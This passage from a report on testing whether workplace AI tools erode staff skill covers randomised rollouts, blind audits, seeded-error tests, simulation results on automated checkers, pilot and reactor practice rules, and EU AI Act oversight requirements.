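By the end of June in year 2, the teams drawn first have had the tool for a year, the teams drawn third have never had it, and all have been through the same budget season. If unaided scores have dropped in the teams drawn first but not in those drawn third, the tool is the likely cause, because only chance decided the order.

Many employers already stagger rollouts, so randomizing the order requires little extra beyond the tests and any delay to the last teams. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, did this with software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that UW Health chose the design because it couldn't practically equip everyone at once. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes a health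 system that gave similar software to thousands of clinicians on a single date, which left no colleagues without it for comparison. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Stanford Health Care staged its rollout, but doctors chose whether to use the software and for which patients, which reintroduced self-selection.

A stepped-wedge rollout can detect overreliance or deskilling that develops while some teams are still waiting for the tool, which in the council's schedule means within a year. The comparison is also weakened if waiting teams are exposed to the tool before their turn.

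### Comparison groups that last for years

Detecting slower harms requires some randomly chosen teams to work without the tool for two years or more. This gives the clearest evidence on deskilling and on harms that accumulate in the work, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. But if the tool saves each person 15 minutes a day, roughly the email saving in the Copilot experiment by Dillon and colleagues, a comparison group of 20 people loses about 1,100 hours of working time a year. Some people also refuse to take part, as METR found with software developers, while others leave or start using AI on their own.

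Randomised encouragement is a fallback when people won't give AI up. Everyone may use the tool, but a randomly chosen half are offered a reason to do some work without it, such as a bonus for preparing one report a week by hand. The evaluator then compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose the offer raises the share of people who regularly work by hand from 10 to 35 percent, and a year later the group that got it scores 2 points higher on an unaided test. Dividing 2 by the 0.25 increase in that share, as in the earlier correction for non-use, gives a benefit of 8 points for those who practised because of the offer.

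If the invitation came with a course on checking, the course might have raised the scores instead. The comparison also needs about 16 times as many people as one in which everybody complied. It doesn't measure the effect on people who would not work by hand for any bonus, and they may be losing the most skill.

### Following newcomers separately

An office with many experienced staff can have stable average performance while its newcomers fail to learn the job. To detect this, the employer could randomly assign half of its new recruits to get the tool on their first day and the other half to get it after a year, and test both groups without it after 6, 12 and 24 months. The tests should include finding other people's mistakes, because newcomers will eventually have to review work as well as produce it. An employer unwilling to randomise could compare new recruits' scores with those of earlier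 recruits at the same length of service, if it had kept the earlier scores.

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people in each group. Few employers hire 126 people into one job in a year, so most would have to combine several years of hires or join with other firms. Withholding the tool also gives up a large benefit where newcomers gain most from it, as in the American support study. Recruits who struggle may leave before the later tests, which would make their group look better than it is, so the evaluator should report how many people left each group and the leavers' last scores. Eventually, few recruits may have learned the basics without AI at school or university.

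### Blind audits and later outcomes

To find out how many real errors get through, an auditor has to check a random sample of finished work without knowing whether AI was involved. The auditor also needs the source material, because the finished work alone doesn't show what is missing from it. *One note in three* (2026) summarises a study of two commercial products that draft medical notes. Omissions made up 54 percent of one product's errors and 83 percent of the other's.

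Auditors miss errors too, and having two of them check the same sample gives an estimate of how many. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second auditor has found 60 percent of the first one's errors. If she found the same share of all the errors, the sample contains about 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together they found 36, so they missed about four. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both auditors to find.

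Audits take a lot of time when errors are rare. To detect a doubling from 2 to 4 errors per 100 outputs with 80 percent power, an evaluator needs about 1,140 outputs in each period. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 285 hours per period.

Evaluators should check the same sample again later, because some mistakes become visible only when a customer appeals or a patient returns. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for random samples of AI-generated work, what kind of review it had, how severe any defects were, and whether someone discovered them during review, before the work went into use, or afterwards. A growing share of late discoveries would suggest that reviewers were missing more. Other employers could use the same log. In customer service, Ni and colleagues recommend looking at speed, ratings and repeat contacts together. Later outcomes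 take time to appear and many other things affect them, so they are better for confirming a problem than for detecting one early.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Better software can make this testing more necessary, as Gan and Gan show with a mathematical model. In the model, an organisation detects errors using human expertise, an automated checker and basic checks that need no special training. Each extra piece of evidence usually prevents fewer errors than the one before. When the checker improves, an hour of human practice therefore prevents fewer errors as long as the checker works, and an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from errors pays for less practice. It does so even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from its errors.

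| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker detects nearly all errors until the checker fails after working for a long time. It then detects 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. People with no specific training would detect 12.6 percent. The gap narrows because retraining starts at once.

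These figures come from a simulation, with settings that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. For example, the checker is out of action 20 percent of the time, and skill fades by 15 percent per period without practice or training. In the model, the organisation with the best checker still does better over the long run, missing 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. But when the checker is out of action, the organisation with the best one misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other.

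Requiring the organisation to always be able to detect half of all errors without the checker would cost nothing extra with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent more with the best one. If the checker failed, the organisation could also flag more work. Accepting false alarms on 20 percent of correct work instead of 5 percent would raise initial detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra skill. A promise to retrain people helps less, because training takes time. In a separate example, skill fades by 10 percent per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout must start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.37.

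The main result of Gan and Gan's model depends on the checking tool being a substitute for human skill. They acknowledge that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, in which case a better tool could be a reason to train people more, and they propose a study to find out what happens in practice. Teams doing a recurring task would get a checking tool in random order. Researchers would measure everyone's expertise beforehand, record how much they practised, trained and relied on the tool, and periodically test them without it on cases with known answers. A separately randomised training programme would show whether training can replace the lost practice.

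If unaided detection held steady even though people practised less, skill would be more durable in that job than the model assumes. If modest training kept it steady, employers would have an inexpensive way to preserve skill. To detect a decline, researchers would need to combine many people's results or wait several periods. The decline in the illustration is 0.37 per period in units of $d'^2$, while a single test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases has a standard error of about 0.8.

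### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Regulators of some safety-critical jobs already require recent practice. US federal rules (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*) require nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse failures, often on a simulator. They practise for a loss of coolant every year and, every two years, for a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the reactor's power.

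eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an advanced simulator, within the past 90 days. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

The pilot rule does not specify how much of the flying must be by hand, which became a problem, according to Gan and Gan. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. In 2016, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. Recent practice seems to matter, since in a study of 126 airline pilots it predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But this is a correlation, and a minimum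 number of shifts or landings doesn't guarantee that people can still do the job. The reactor rules are a better model for AI users because they combine practice with regular tests.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets human oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. These rules would not normally apply to a tool for drafting routine emails. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor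 the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before introducing it at the workplace.

Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, with or without the tool, or to make sure they stay competent after the AI takes over the routine work. An employer could keep logs for only the minimum six months and have no first-year records left to compare with the second year's. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. Seeding errors would be one way to test whether oversight is effective.

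An amending EU law, published in EUR-Lex, postpones the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also requires employers to support their staff's "AI literacy", but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

### Objections to testing people this way

How much an employer spends on these evaluations should depend on the harm an uncaught error could do. For a tool that suggests meeting times, they cost more than they are worth. A test before the rollout is the cheapest part and the only one an employer can't add later.

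Staff may object to having errors planted in their work, with good reason if a manager uses the results against them. The employer can tell staff that errors will be planted but not when, report only group results, and agree in advance not to discipline anyone over a planted error. At UW Health, the clinicians in the trial consented to the research. The hospital was buying the software anyway, and its ethics board reviewed the study as posing no more than minimal risk. But if only people comfortable with testing consent, self-selection will bias the results, so routine quality checks that cover everyone may be more accurate than a voluntary study.

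Patient safety is a stronger objection. A planted error that reaches a patient would be indefensible, so a hospital should use one only where a later step is certain to remove it. At airports, for example, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. For prescriptions, using past cases with confirmed outcomes is safer than altering live records. Turning off a helpful tool can also harm patients. A hospital can often avoid this by having the doctor record her judgement before she sees the AI's, then letting her revise it. She might look less carefully if she knows the AI will come next, so the hospital should check her first judgements against a formal test.

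If the tools keep improving, unaided skill will no longer matter in some jobs. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no people who can do the work unaided if it has a second independent checker, or can safely delay decisions until the tool is working again. Otherwise, people still need the skill to make decisions that can't wait and to catch the tool's mistakes. An employer can test whether they catch those mistakes by comparing the error rate before and after human review. If review removes hardly any errors, the employer should either improve it or stop relying on it as a safeguard.

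### A minimum design and a fuller one

For an ordinary employer, such as the council with 40 reviewers, a reasonable minimum is one round of tests before the rollout and one each year afterwards. In each round, every reviewer checks 22 pages without the tool, 11 of them with a seeded error. Half the reviewers get one set of pages first and a second set a year later, and the rest get them in the opposite order, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for a decline. Over the same few months, an analyst plants 11 more errors per reviewer in live work and records false alarms there too. That gives 440 seeded errors in each setting, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 60 percent, after allowing for a correlation of 0.02 within reviewers.

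At 5 minutes a page for the test and 10 minutes to plant and remove each live error, a round takes about 150 hours, or about 7 percent of the year's saving if the tool saves each reviewer 15 minutes a day. The council should also audit perhaps 200 finished reports a year. That is too few to detect a small rise in errors, but it will show which mistakes people make and therefore which ones to plant. The council should keep newcomers' scores in a separate file, along with the dates when the supplier changed the model. If it introduces the tool in stages, it should choose the order at random. An office of five people can't detect much and would do better to pool its results with similar offices.

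Safety-critical work justifies much more extensive trials. Several hospitals could introduce a diagnostic tool in random order, with at least six months between groups, and keep a comparison group without it for two years or more unless the tool is clearly better for patients. Each hospital would test its doctors every year, with and without the tool, on cases with confirmed answers, and test the tool alone after every update. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The hospitals could randomise the amount of unaided practice to learn how much is enough.

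The hospitals would also follow trainees from their first day, audit random samples blind, link those samples to patients' outcomes years later, and rehearse a failure of the tool during a normal shift. An outside evaluator should register the main outcomes in advance, including the unaided detection rate below which the hospitals will require more practice. Otherwise, after two years of faster work, the hospitals could easily decide that a lower rate is acceptable.
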